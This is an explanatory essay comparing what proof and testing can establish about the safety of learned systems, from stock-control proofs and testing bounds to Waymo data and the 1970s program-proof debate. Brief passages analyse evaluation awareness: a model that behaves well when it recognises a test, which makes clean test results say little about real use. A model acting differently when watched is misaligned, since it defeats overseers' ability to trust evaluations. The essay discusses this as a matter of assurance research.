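# Proof, testing and trust: how engineers' training shapes what they accept as evidence that a learned system is safe

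## Two trainings and what each counts as evidence of safety

Engineers have two main ways to check whether software does what it should. They can prove mathematically that it meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers, or they can run it on examples and count how often it gets them right. Proof is the method of formal verification, a branch of computer science that chip makers, aircraft makers and railway suppliers use for some of their most critical parts. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers fit a system to data instead of writing out its rules, ordinarily relies on testing with examples. Universities have mostly taught the two methods to different students. People from both backgrounds now have to judge whether the machine-learned systems that companies are putting into cars, hospitals and general-purpose assistants are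 safe, and they do not always ask for the same evidence.

### Proving a rule about stock

A shop's stock-control program might have a single rule, that the stock of an item never goes below zero. To prove anything about the program, an engineer first turns this rule into a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The specification could be "in every state the program can reach, s ≥ 0", where s is the recorded number of units.

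Next the engineer needs a model of the program. Suppose it starts at s = 0 and can do two things. When a delivery of n units arrives (n ≥ 0), it adds n to s. When a customer orders n units, it subtracts n from s if n ≤ s; otherwise it refuses the order and leaves s unchanged.

The proof goes step by step. The rule holds at the start, because 0 ≥ 0. Suppose it holds at some later moment. A delivery adds a non-negative number to a non-negative number, so the result cannot be negative. An accepted order leaves s − n, which is at least zero because the program accepts an order only when n ≤ s. A refused order changes nothing. Since no single step can break the rule, no sequence of steps can, and nobody had to try the sequences out. This is an example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a written specification for every input the specification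 covers.

A proof on paper is enough for a program this small. For an operating system, the proof has far more steps than a person can reliably read, so engineers write it in a formal language and give it to a proof checker, a program such as the core of Lean or Rocq that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. They still have to trust everything that must be correct for the proof to count, which is called the trusted base: the checker, the axioms, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the hardware, and the assumptions about the environment. For example, the shop's proof assumes that s can be a whole number of any size, but many programs store such numbers in 32 bits, where 2,147,483,647 plus one can come out negative.

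A careful engineer would put that limit into the model, but theft is harder to include. If someone takes a box from the back room, the record stays at five while the shelf holds four, and the theorem is still true. A program that refused every order would also satisfy the specification. The specification gap is the difference between what engineers proved and what people wanted to be true of the real system.

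*Trustworthy AI*, a review article for both verification and AI researchers, expresses the general pattern as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that given the environment E, the model M satisfies the property P. In the shop, M is the pair of operations, P is s ≥ 0, and E includes the assumption that no supplier delivers a negative number of boxes.

### Why the same steps stall on a pedestrian

A learned system, such as a camera system that has to notice pedestrians, differs from the stock program because its behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data, not from rules written by a programmer. M is still available, since the system is a very long but exact calculation from pixel values to labels. P is hard to specify, because "For every image that contains a pedestrian, the output is *pedestrian*" requires a definition of "contains a pedestrian" for a grid of numbers between 0 and 255.

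Defining a pedestrian by parts, such as legs, arms, a torso and a head, doesn't give an engineer a usable specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of how the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 fits machine learning, explains that "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for verifying perception systems with simulators, goes further and argues that anyone who could infallibly read the number and position of pedestrians from an image would already have solved the camera system's problem. A full specification for the camera would therefore be a perfect pedestrian detector, whereas the shop's specification was one line long and was independent of the program.

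The problem extends beyond that one example. In its essay *Formal methods + AI*, Galois, a company that specialises in verification, makes the same concession about telling a stop sign from a tree. The essay adds that machine learning does best exactly where people lack a good definition of the thing in question.

Chatbots are even harder to specify. The input can be any text that anybody types, and a specification of "honest answer" would have to settle what is true for every possible question. Honesty also depends on whether the system faithfully presents the information it has. An engineer could prove that the ordinary software around a chatbot never prints a card number from a given list. That proof would be useful, but it would fall far short of showing that the chatbot is honest. According to *Trustworthy AI*, verification of AI systems "will be limited to what can be formalized".

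So developers measure how well learned systems perform. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) sets out the mathematics. For an input x with right answer y, the loss L(h(x), y) is a number that records how bad the system h's answer is, such as 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Developers would like to minimise the risk, R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], which is the average loss over everything the system could meet, weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody knows those frequencies, so developers instead minimise the average loss over the m examples they have, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ). They rely on theorems under which this average approaches the risk as m grows, provided the examples come from the same source as the cases in use.

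A system can score well on its training examples by fitting their quirks, so developers compute the average again on examples they kept out of training, called a held-out test. If the system mislabels 200 of 10,000 such photographs, its error rate is 2%. A benchmark is a test set and scoring rule that a whole field adopts so that people can compare systems. Chatbot developers do much the same with large sets of questions, which people or other programs grade.

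The 2% figure describes those photographs and applies to others only to the extent that they are similar. When the conditions of use differ from the conditions of testing, as when a system tested in California is used in snow, engineers call this distribution shift. Language models may also be able to detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, which can make their test behaviour unrepresentative.

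Varshney, who worked on machine learning at IBM, raised a different objection from within the field, that good average performance is not enough to show that a system is safe. A web portal can test its system for picking news stories on billions of clicks, and a bad pick does little harm, so average performance is what matters. A diagnostic system may be used on only a handful of patients, and the worst error then matters more than the average.

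### Safety engineering

Safety engineers, who work on systems such as reactors and aircraft, are trained to start with hazards, the ways a system could hurt someone, and work out what could cause each one. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event, such as a car failing to brake for a person, and trace back through the combinations of failures that would produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start with the ways each part could fail and work out the consequences. They then reduce the risks, decide how much risk is acceptable, and record their reasons. Industry standards such as ISO 26262 set out much of this procedure.

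The record often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear engineering formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the car stops for an adult standing in its lane in daylight". Evidence can be a test result, a simulation or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and is the part people most easily leave out.

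Lee and colleagues list both formal proofs and test results as evidence that can support a traditional safety case. An engineer could prove that the brake controller always acts on an alarm, test how often the camera system raises one, and use both results to support the claim about the car.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a learned component that triggers emergency braking for pedestrians in a simulated world. Its developers had no definition of a pedestrian in pixels, so they listed the pedestrians in the simulator's object catalogue: men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. They required the training data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and made a table linking each data requirement to the safety requirements it served. The list of pedestrians includes no girls or female road workers. Anyone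 who reads the safety case can see these omissions and ask what they imply, which would not be possible from a single accuracy figure.

AI researchers have since borrowed the idea, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Developers also write risk reports, in which they argue how large the risks from their models are. Feakins and colleagues criticise this borrowing. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests such as the one for bird strikes are only one step among many. In much of the AI work they reviewed, the argument is instead based on tests of a finished model in which nobody found the dangerous behaviour.

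Lee and colleagues partly answer this safety engineer's view of a neighbouring field. Traditional safety cases assume that people designed the system to a specification and understand how its parts behave. Developers of large AI models discover what the models can do after training them, so they have less design history to use in a safety argument. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the systems themselves and would arise whatever the engineers' training.

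### Epistemic cultures and professional generations

Sociologists of science had already met the same difficulty in separating people from the materials they work with. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Karin Knorr Cetina studied a particle physics laboratory and a molecular biology laboratory, and concluded that no single scientific method covered both. She used the term "epistemic culture" for the shared practices by which a group of experts makes and accepts knowledge.

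Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* describes the physicists as spending more time studying their own detector than the particles. They held that measurements "mean nothing by themselves" until someone combines them with theory and simulation. When they had about 45 competing sets of assumptions about the inside of the proton, they ran the calculation with the various sets and included the spread between the answers as an error term. The molecular biologists did no such analysis. When a procedure failed, they seldom tried to find out why and instead varied it until some version worked. Both groups called their work empirical, and both were successful.

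Biologists change something and keep what works, and they defend this practice as suited to their material. If a virus that carries DNA into a cell produces the wrong protein, no calculation can subtract the mistake afterwards, so someone has to remake the virus. Testing may similarly suit a system that nobody can specify. The broader comparison of machine-learning engineers to biologists and verification engineers to physicists is loose, because physicists' error terms are closer to statistics than to proof.

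In *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, Kruse and Silvast trace how later researchers extended the concept of epistemic cultures from sciences to professions, including forensic work. Long training separates specialists, but their cultures can merge, or cooperate for years without merging. We can't assume in advance which of these has happened between verification and machine learning.

Calling engineers who want proofs "old-school" brings in age, and the standard source on generations is a 1928 essay by the sociologist Karl Mannheim. He argued that people form a generation when they experience the same events at the same stage of life, because early impressions shape how they take in everything later. A shared birth year is not enough. Young people in China and Germany around 1800 were the same age but had almost no experiences in common. Members of a generation can also disagree. Among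 young Germans of that period, romantic conservatives and rationalist liberals had lived through the same upheavals but drew opposite conclusions, and Mannheim called such groups separate "units" of one generation. He also rejected the idea that the young are progressive by nature.

The term "professional generation" adapts Mannheim's idea of a generation to working life. It means people who entered a profession under the same methods, tools and formative events, whatever their age. A physicist who moves into machine learning at 45 belongs to the same professional generation as a graduate who starts that year. This assumes that the first years in a profession shape people in the way Mannheim thought youth did.

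### Age, training and present job

A 60-year-old who verifies flight-control code for an aircraft maker and a 28-year-old who improves a chatbot at a start-up might disagree about what would show a system to be safe. The reason could be their ages, what their teachers taught them, or what their employers and regulators now require. Because they differ in all of these, no one can tell from their disagreement which one matters.

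Other people could help separate the effect of training from those of age and job. A 28-year-old who has just learned to write proofs in Lean would help separate training from age, as would a 60-year-old statistician who has used held-out tests for an entire career. An engineer with a doctorate in verification who now designs tests at an AI company would help separate training from job. If that engineer soon asks for the same evidence as the new colleagues do, the job probably matters more than the training. Selection could also explain some of the apparent effect of training, since people who already like certainty may choose courses in logic.

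The two camps are simplified types, and many people belong to both. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, write as formal-methods researchers, yet they aim for "strong, ideally provable" assurance and count verification by simulation among the useful methods. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, acknowledges that a specification for perception may be impossible to write. The toolkit's users instead specify how the whole system should behave, for example that the car never hits anything, and look for failures in simulation.

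*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles using Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic* (Hekmatnejad, 2022) offers a partial way around the missing definition. Before the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, but its software never settled on one classification. An engineer can require that a system classify an object correctly in at least four of every five video frames, write that requirement in formal logic, and check it against recorded data. Whether engineers call this verification or testing depends mostly on their department. Even Galois, which sells proofs, considers testing sufficient for a system that recommends films from a curated list.

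Because the two trainings overlap so much, the difference between them still has to be established, and it may be small. Studies would need to test whether people with different training hold different standards of evidence when they have the same age and job and are judging the same system. They would also need to test whether those standards change any decisions about alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. An engineer may argue for proof at conferences and still approve a release on test scores because no other evidence is available at the time.

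## Theory: what a proof and a test can each establish

An engineer who approves a release on clean test scores is relying on a short calculation, whether or not anybody writes it down. That calculation sets a firm limit on what testing can show.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails on every trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that n trials in a row all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could still be. By the usual 95% convention, the upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would turn up only one time in twenty:

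(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. For a hundred error-free trials, the exact answer is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. Ten thousand photographs without a mistake would put a camera system's error rate below 0.0003, or about one in 3,300.

That is a good result for a day's testing, and it is enough for many products, but not for aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most often quoted requirement for civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. The requirement isn't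 excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of suffering one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated an even longer time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see one failure with a single unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

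Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate the trend. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli assumed, for the sake of argument, that the trend would continue perfectly. Programmers would still have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear (its closeness to the figure above is a coincidence).

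The other workaround is to have separate teams write the same program and take the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence allows. Even an experiment with no shared failures would have proved little. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and at least two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and a tester who infers independence from that will underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

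Butler and Finelli concluded that for such experiments "negative results are possible, but never positive results". For the same reason, they argued, no experiment can show whether formal verification or voting among multiple versions of a program produces safer software at these levels, so anyone who chooses between them is extrapolating or arguing from principle.

Littlewood and Strigini put a number on how much an engineer's starting opinion then matters. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

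((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe the prior belief. An observer with no opinion at all has, in effect, a = 1 and b = 0, and setting t = t₀ then gives one half. A thousand clean hours therefore buy an even chance of a thousand more, and even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion clean hours first. Now take an observer who starts with a = 1 and b = 1,000,000, that is, with an even-odds expectation of a million hours. The same thousand-hour test moves that expectation to 1,001,000 hours. Both observers have updated correctly on the same evidence, and they still disagree by a factor of a thousand. If training shapes what engineers believe about a development method before they see any results, it could produce exactly this kind of disagreement without either side making a mistake.

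Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the faults that appear most often get fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out.

### Where the numbers are within reach

Statistical testing is still useful when a system seldom has to act. By Butler and Finelli's figures, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days if a system handles one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but a reactor's emergency shutdown system is closer to the once-a-month case. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allow anyone to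 assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can give a defensible figure for software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

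Standards have dealt with the gap unevenly. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way. Civil aviation's software guidelines avoid failure probabilities altogether and call for more rigorous development the worse a failure would be. Despite its demanding safety requirements, aviation has therefore long accepted software on evidence that is mostly neither a proof nor a measured failure rate.

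Learned components may bring back numerical targets. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects aviation regulators to require them, and works through the example of a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs on an airfield. Because the pilot is still looking out of the window, a missed sign counts as a minor failure, and the learned component's target is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. By the rule above, 15,000 flights without a miss would support that target, and an airline could fly that many.

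### Miles without a driver

Driving falls between the airliner and the airfield sign. In 2013 American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a car has to cover a great distance before its record on deaths means anything. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, used the same equation as above in the form

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence level and R is the probability of completing a mile without a death. With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

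This is the most favourable case, in which nobody dies, and it shows only that the cars are no worse than people. If their true fatality rate were 20% below the human one, a test would need about five billion miles to have an even chance of showing that they are better, and 11 billion miles (518 years for the same hundred cars) to have an 80% chance. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety".

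Some safety engineers already knew this kind of calculation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a thread on one of their mailing lists, Peter Bernard Ladkin shared a link to the paper nine years after it came out and said that some people on the list had been doing such calculations "for decades". He hadn't read the paper. One email is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if two professions worked on the same problem and seldom read each other's work.

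When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, which is within 2% of the 275 million. That mileage alone does not show how Waymo's fatality rate compares with that of human drivers, and its published tables do not give a separate count of deaths because they combine them with serious injuries. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on Waymo's fatality rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the average for American drivers in 2013. One death would raise that limit to about 1.75.

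The record on serious injuries is far stronger. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Extending the zero-failure calculation to three observed events gives an upper limit of 7.75 events, or 0.03 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so it would have to be about seven times too high to eliminate the difference.

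| | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The benchmark involves choices. Waymo builds it from police records in the cities where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injuries of any kind, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It doesn't adjust the figures for serious injuries, which if anything favours the humans. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found that the robotaxis crashed less often, though with a smaller gap. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06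 for human drivers.

Other features of the data matter more for deaths. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), whereas the figure of 1.09 covers every road in the country. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Because an empty robotaxi has no occupant who could die, it would have fewer deaths per mile than a car with a human driver even if it drove no better.

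Nearly all of this evidence arrived after the cars were on public roads without drivers, and that timing may matter most to anyone who has to decide on a release. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by its safety case. Kalra and Paddock had expected something like this, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as the evidence comes in.

### When tests stop resembling use

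All these calculations depend on the trials resembling the cases the system will meet. Most software does the same thing whenever it gets the same input in the same state, and so does a trained network that has stopped learning, so the chance comes from the inputs. The failure probability, as Pai defines it, is Varshney's risk with a loss of 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, so it depends on how often each input occurs in use. If those frequencies change, the failure rate changes, even if the system stays the same.

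Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from what a verification engineer would like to prove, which is that the output satisfies the safety guarantees for every input that satisfies the assumptions about the environment. Burton says that nobody can prove this in practice for a realistic learned system, and so requires only that the guarantees hold with a minimum acceptable probability. The probability that they hold depends on the distribution of inputs, which no one can fully describe either.

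How much does a mismatch cost? Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work out an answer for a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2% of signs. They set a very strict confidence level of 99.99%, at which the component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. Then they suppose that a small share of its work, s, falls outside what the test images cover, because the car has crossed into France, say, or the signs have a new design. No one has tested those cases, so they assume the worst, that the component fails on all of them. If p is the limit from testing, the overall failure probability is at most

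p(1 − s) + s

With s = 0.0005, the component has to reach about 0.15% in testing instead of 0.2%, which is tolerable. But if s were 0.002, the out-of-scope cases would use up the whole 0.2% allowance, and no test result would be enough. For a target of one in a billion, an engineer would have to know that fewer than one case in a billion falls outside the scope of the tests. Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone can't usually supply s, so the calculation depends partly on expert estimates.

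Evaluation awareness breaks the assumption more seriously, because a model that recognises tests could behave differently when it is being tested, whereas the chance of snow is the same whether or not anyone is testing. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise fails at rate p. Let q be the share of test cases that it mistakes for real use. Failures then turn up in testing at the rate q × p, so n clean trials show only that q × p is below 3/n, which puts p below 3/(nq). With 10,000 clean trials and a model that never recognises a test, the limit is the familiar 0.0003. If the model mistakes one test in a hundred for real use, the limit rises to 0.03. If it mistakes only one in 10,000, the formula gives 3, which doesn't limit p because a probability can't exceed 1. More tests of the same kind help only in proportion to q, which the tester doesn't know.

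A proof does not have this weakness, because it covers every input in a set, whether or not the input looks like a test. But it is hard to choose a set that people care about.

### A proof about a neighbourhood

Since nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, researchers who verify neural networks, the layered calculations inside most modern learned systems, mostly prove something more modest. They take one picture x, to which the network f gives some label, and prove that no small change to the picture alters the label:

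for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

This property is called local robustness. The expression ‖x′ − x‖ measures the distance between two pictures, often as the largest change in any single pixel, and ε is the largest distance allowed. If each pixel in a small greyscale picture of 784 pixels can change by up to two steps on the scale from 0 to 255, it has five possible values. The theorem then covers about 5⁷⁸⁴ pictures, a number with 548 digits, and testing could check only a negligible fraction of them.

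*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, a December 2025 survey by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, divides proof methods into complete and incomplete ones. A complete method turns the network into a set of constraints, adds the constraint that the label changes, and uses a solver to search for a picture that satisfies them all. The property holds if the solver shows that no such picture exists, but if it finds one, the engineer has an actual picture that fools the network. The method always gets an answer given enough time, but large networks take impractically long.

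Incomplete methods calculate with ranges instead of exact values. If one pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.2 and 0.6. A program can carry such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the winning label's score stays ahead across the whole final range, the network is proved robust for those inputs. But the ranges can be too wide. Suppose two units in the network both copy the first pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true answer is always zero, but a program that doesn't track where the copies came from gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. It may then raise a false alarm about a robust network, though it never misses a real violation.

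Local robustness does not imply correctness. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the theorem guarantees that it will make the same mistake for every nearby picture. "Nearby" also has little to do with what people see. Sliding the whole picture one pixel to the left can change many pixel values by far more than ε, although the two pictures look identical to a driver. Snow and dusk change the picture even more, so the theorem does not cover them either.

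The theorem also covers only one picture. To describe the network as a whole, researchers report the share of held-out pictures for which they can prove robustness. If they can prove it for 9,000 out of 10,000, they have 9,000 theorems, but the 90% figure is a test score. Expecting the same rate on new pictures means assuming that they resemble the held-out ones, which the proof had seemed to make unnecessary.

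Engineers can prove more when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. Dolcetti and colleagues cite an aircraft collision-avoidance network, whose inputs are quantities such as the distance to the other plane. Researchers were able to write real safety requirements in terms of those quantities and prove that the network met some of them.

The other limit on verification is network size. According to the same survey, the networks in the field's verification competition, VNN-COMP, have between a few hundred and a few million parameters. Going into 2026, large language models could have hundreds of billions, roughly 100,000 times as many as the largest competition networks. Most verification research also covers simple feed-forward networks, and few publications address transformers, the design that chatbots use. A verification run can take seconds to days, and engineers must repeat it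 whenever the model changes. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the known methods make them noticeably less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Faster computers would not be enough to prove a chatbot robust, because nobody has a good ε for sentences, meaning a limit on how much the input can change while the answer should stay the same. Adding the word "not" is about as small a change as English allows, but it should change the answer.

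In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini named two general limits of proof. The first is that a proof can contain an error, and users have since found bugs in verified programs. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem. They thought the second limit, the specification gap, was more fundamental, and the philosopher James Fetzer had made the same objection in the 1980s. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

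### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

A simple safety program can be very useful alongside a complex one. In 2012, Bev Littlewood, from the statistical side, and John Rushby, from formal verification, published a result about systems with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe alone. In a reactor, channel A might be a complex program that monitors many signals and determines when to shut down. Channel B is a simpler program that shuts the reactor down if the temperature passes a fixed limit. The system fails only if the reactor needs to shut down and neither channel acts.

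It is tempting to multiply the two failure rates, but that is the independence assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted. A demand that is hard for A is probably hard for B. Littlewood and Rushby replaced B's failure rate with a different quantity, the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would ever fail. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. Then

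P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Multiplying is legitimate here because the second factor concerns whether B has a flaw at all. That doesn't change from one demand to the next, and it has no effect on whether A gets today's demand wrong.

Suppose A has passed 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure, so that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. Suppose also that B is short enough to verify and that, given the proof, the engineers put the chance of a remaining flaw at one in 1,000. The bound is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million demands without a failure.

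The result holds only if each channel can bring about safety without the other and the test demands for A resemble real ones. The first condition suits a shutdown system better than one that has to keep an aircraft flying. The bound covers only failures to act, so needless plant shutdowns by the backup require a separate analysis. "Perfect" means perfect in use, so an error in B's written specification counts as an imperfection even if the proof is flawless.

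Engineers also don't know the two probabilities exactly, and one misunderstanding, such as everybody misreading how the reactor behaves at low power, could make both estimates wrong. If the chance of such a shared mistake is c, the cautious bound is c + (1 − c) × 10⁻⁷. A c of one in 100,000 raises the bound to about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher than before, even though the tests and the proof are the same.

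The one in 1,000 figure is hard to justify from a track record. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper gives a formula: an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a method succeed n times out of n should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten verified programs without a flaw, the chance that the next one has a flaw is still one in twelve. Getting down to one in 1,000 takes 998 flawless programs, all similar enough to count. Few organisations have a record like that, so in practice the figure is largely a judgement, and an engineer's training could affect it. If an engineer who has written proofs for twenty years says one in 10,000 and a colleague who has spent as long finding bugs says one in ten, their results for the same system will be 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵.

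The mathematics allows A to be a learned system. The developers of the earlier chatbot, which must never print a card number from a given list, could train it to refuse, test it on 30,000 realistic requests, and pass its output through a simple filter that they have proved blocks every number on the list. If they put the chance of a flaw in the filter at one in 1,000, the bound on a leak is again one in ten million requests. If the chatbot recognises tests, or attackers choose the requests, the figure for A may be worthless, and then the bound is one in 1,000. This means there are 999 chances in 1,000 that no number on the list ever gets out, and one that somebody finds the flaw and can use it repeatedly, which is different from one leak in every 1,000 requests. The developers can't build a second channel of this kind for honesty, because they would first have to specify an honest answer.

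## Historical studies of the disputes over program proof

An engineer who estimates a one in 1,000 chance that a verified program has a flaw is judging how much a proof should raise confidence. Computer scientists have publicly debated this since 1977, and their papers, letters and interviews show who took which side.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis started the argument with *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a paper they presented at a programming languages conference. Two years later they rewrote it for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, where both academics and practising programmers read it.

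### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician's proof is closer to a message than to the formal proof that a proof checker accepts. Hardly anybody writes formal proofs, so they have little to do with why mathematicians believe a theorem. Colleagues read a proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work, and they find errors as they do so. A published proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. When an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results, they exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. Opinion moved towards the Americans only when a third group reached the American result by a different proof.

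De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line routine to an automatic verifier and comes back to find the word "VERIFIED" and 20,000 lines of proof. They argued that nobody reads proofs of programs, explains them to friends or borrows from them for other programs, so people can only believe them blindly or not at all. They concluded that verification was bound to fail.

Some of their other objections would hold even if people did read the proofs. No proof covers the step from an informal requirement to a specification. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates, with different ones for uphill and downhill. Programs change all the time, and a proof about one version may not carry over to the next.

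De Millo and colleagues also worried about overconfidence, and the programming language Euclid reminded them of the *Titanic*. Euclid was intended for verified programs, and its designers made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs because they thought verified programs shouldn't have any. It is a rare documented case in which faith in proof led designers to leave out a safeguard that would have helped if the specification had missed something.

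The 1977 version was more hopeful. It ended by saying there was "every reason to believe" that social mechanisms could make verification more like ordinary mathematics, whereas the 1979 version held that no comparable process could take place. The 1977 version also includes an anecdote that the later one omits. Jim Morris had built a fast text-searching method into an editing system at Berkeley and proved it correct, but a system programmer who didn't understand the method replaced it with a much slower one.

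### Dijkstra's answer and the letters page

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, replied in 1978 with *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He agreed that mathematicians need to communicate and that long formal proofs convince nobody, but he denied that program proofs have to be long. He called the critics' imaginary verifier, which produced about 66 lines of proof for each line of program, a caricature. He argued that the social process they found missing did exist, because researchers in his field were already exchanging more elegant ways to prove programs correct. He also accused the critics of confusing a love of perfection with a claim to have achieved it.

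Dijkstra then speculated about the motives of De Millo and colleagues. They were heavily involved with APL, a programming language with an unusually rich set of expressions, and he wondered whether APL users felt threatened by progress in proving programs written in other languages. His speculation is an early version of the idea that people's tools shape the evidence they accept, but he had no evidence for it and admitted that he was guessing.

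The magazine printed readers' reactions in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, wrote that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or doesn't, and that its correctness is not decided by "a general election". He likened programmers who could only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on some diagrams.

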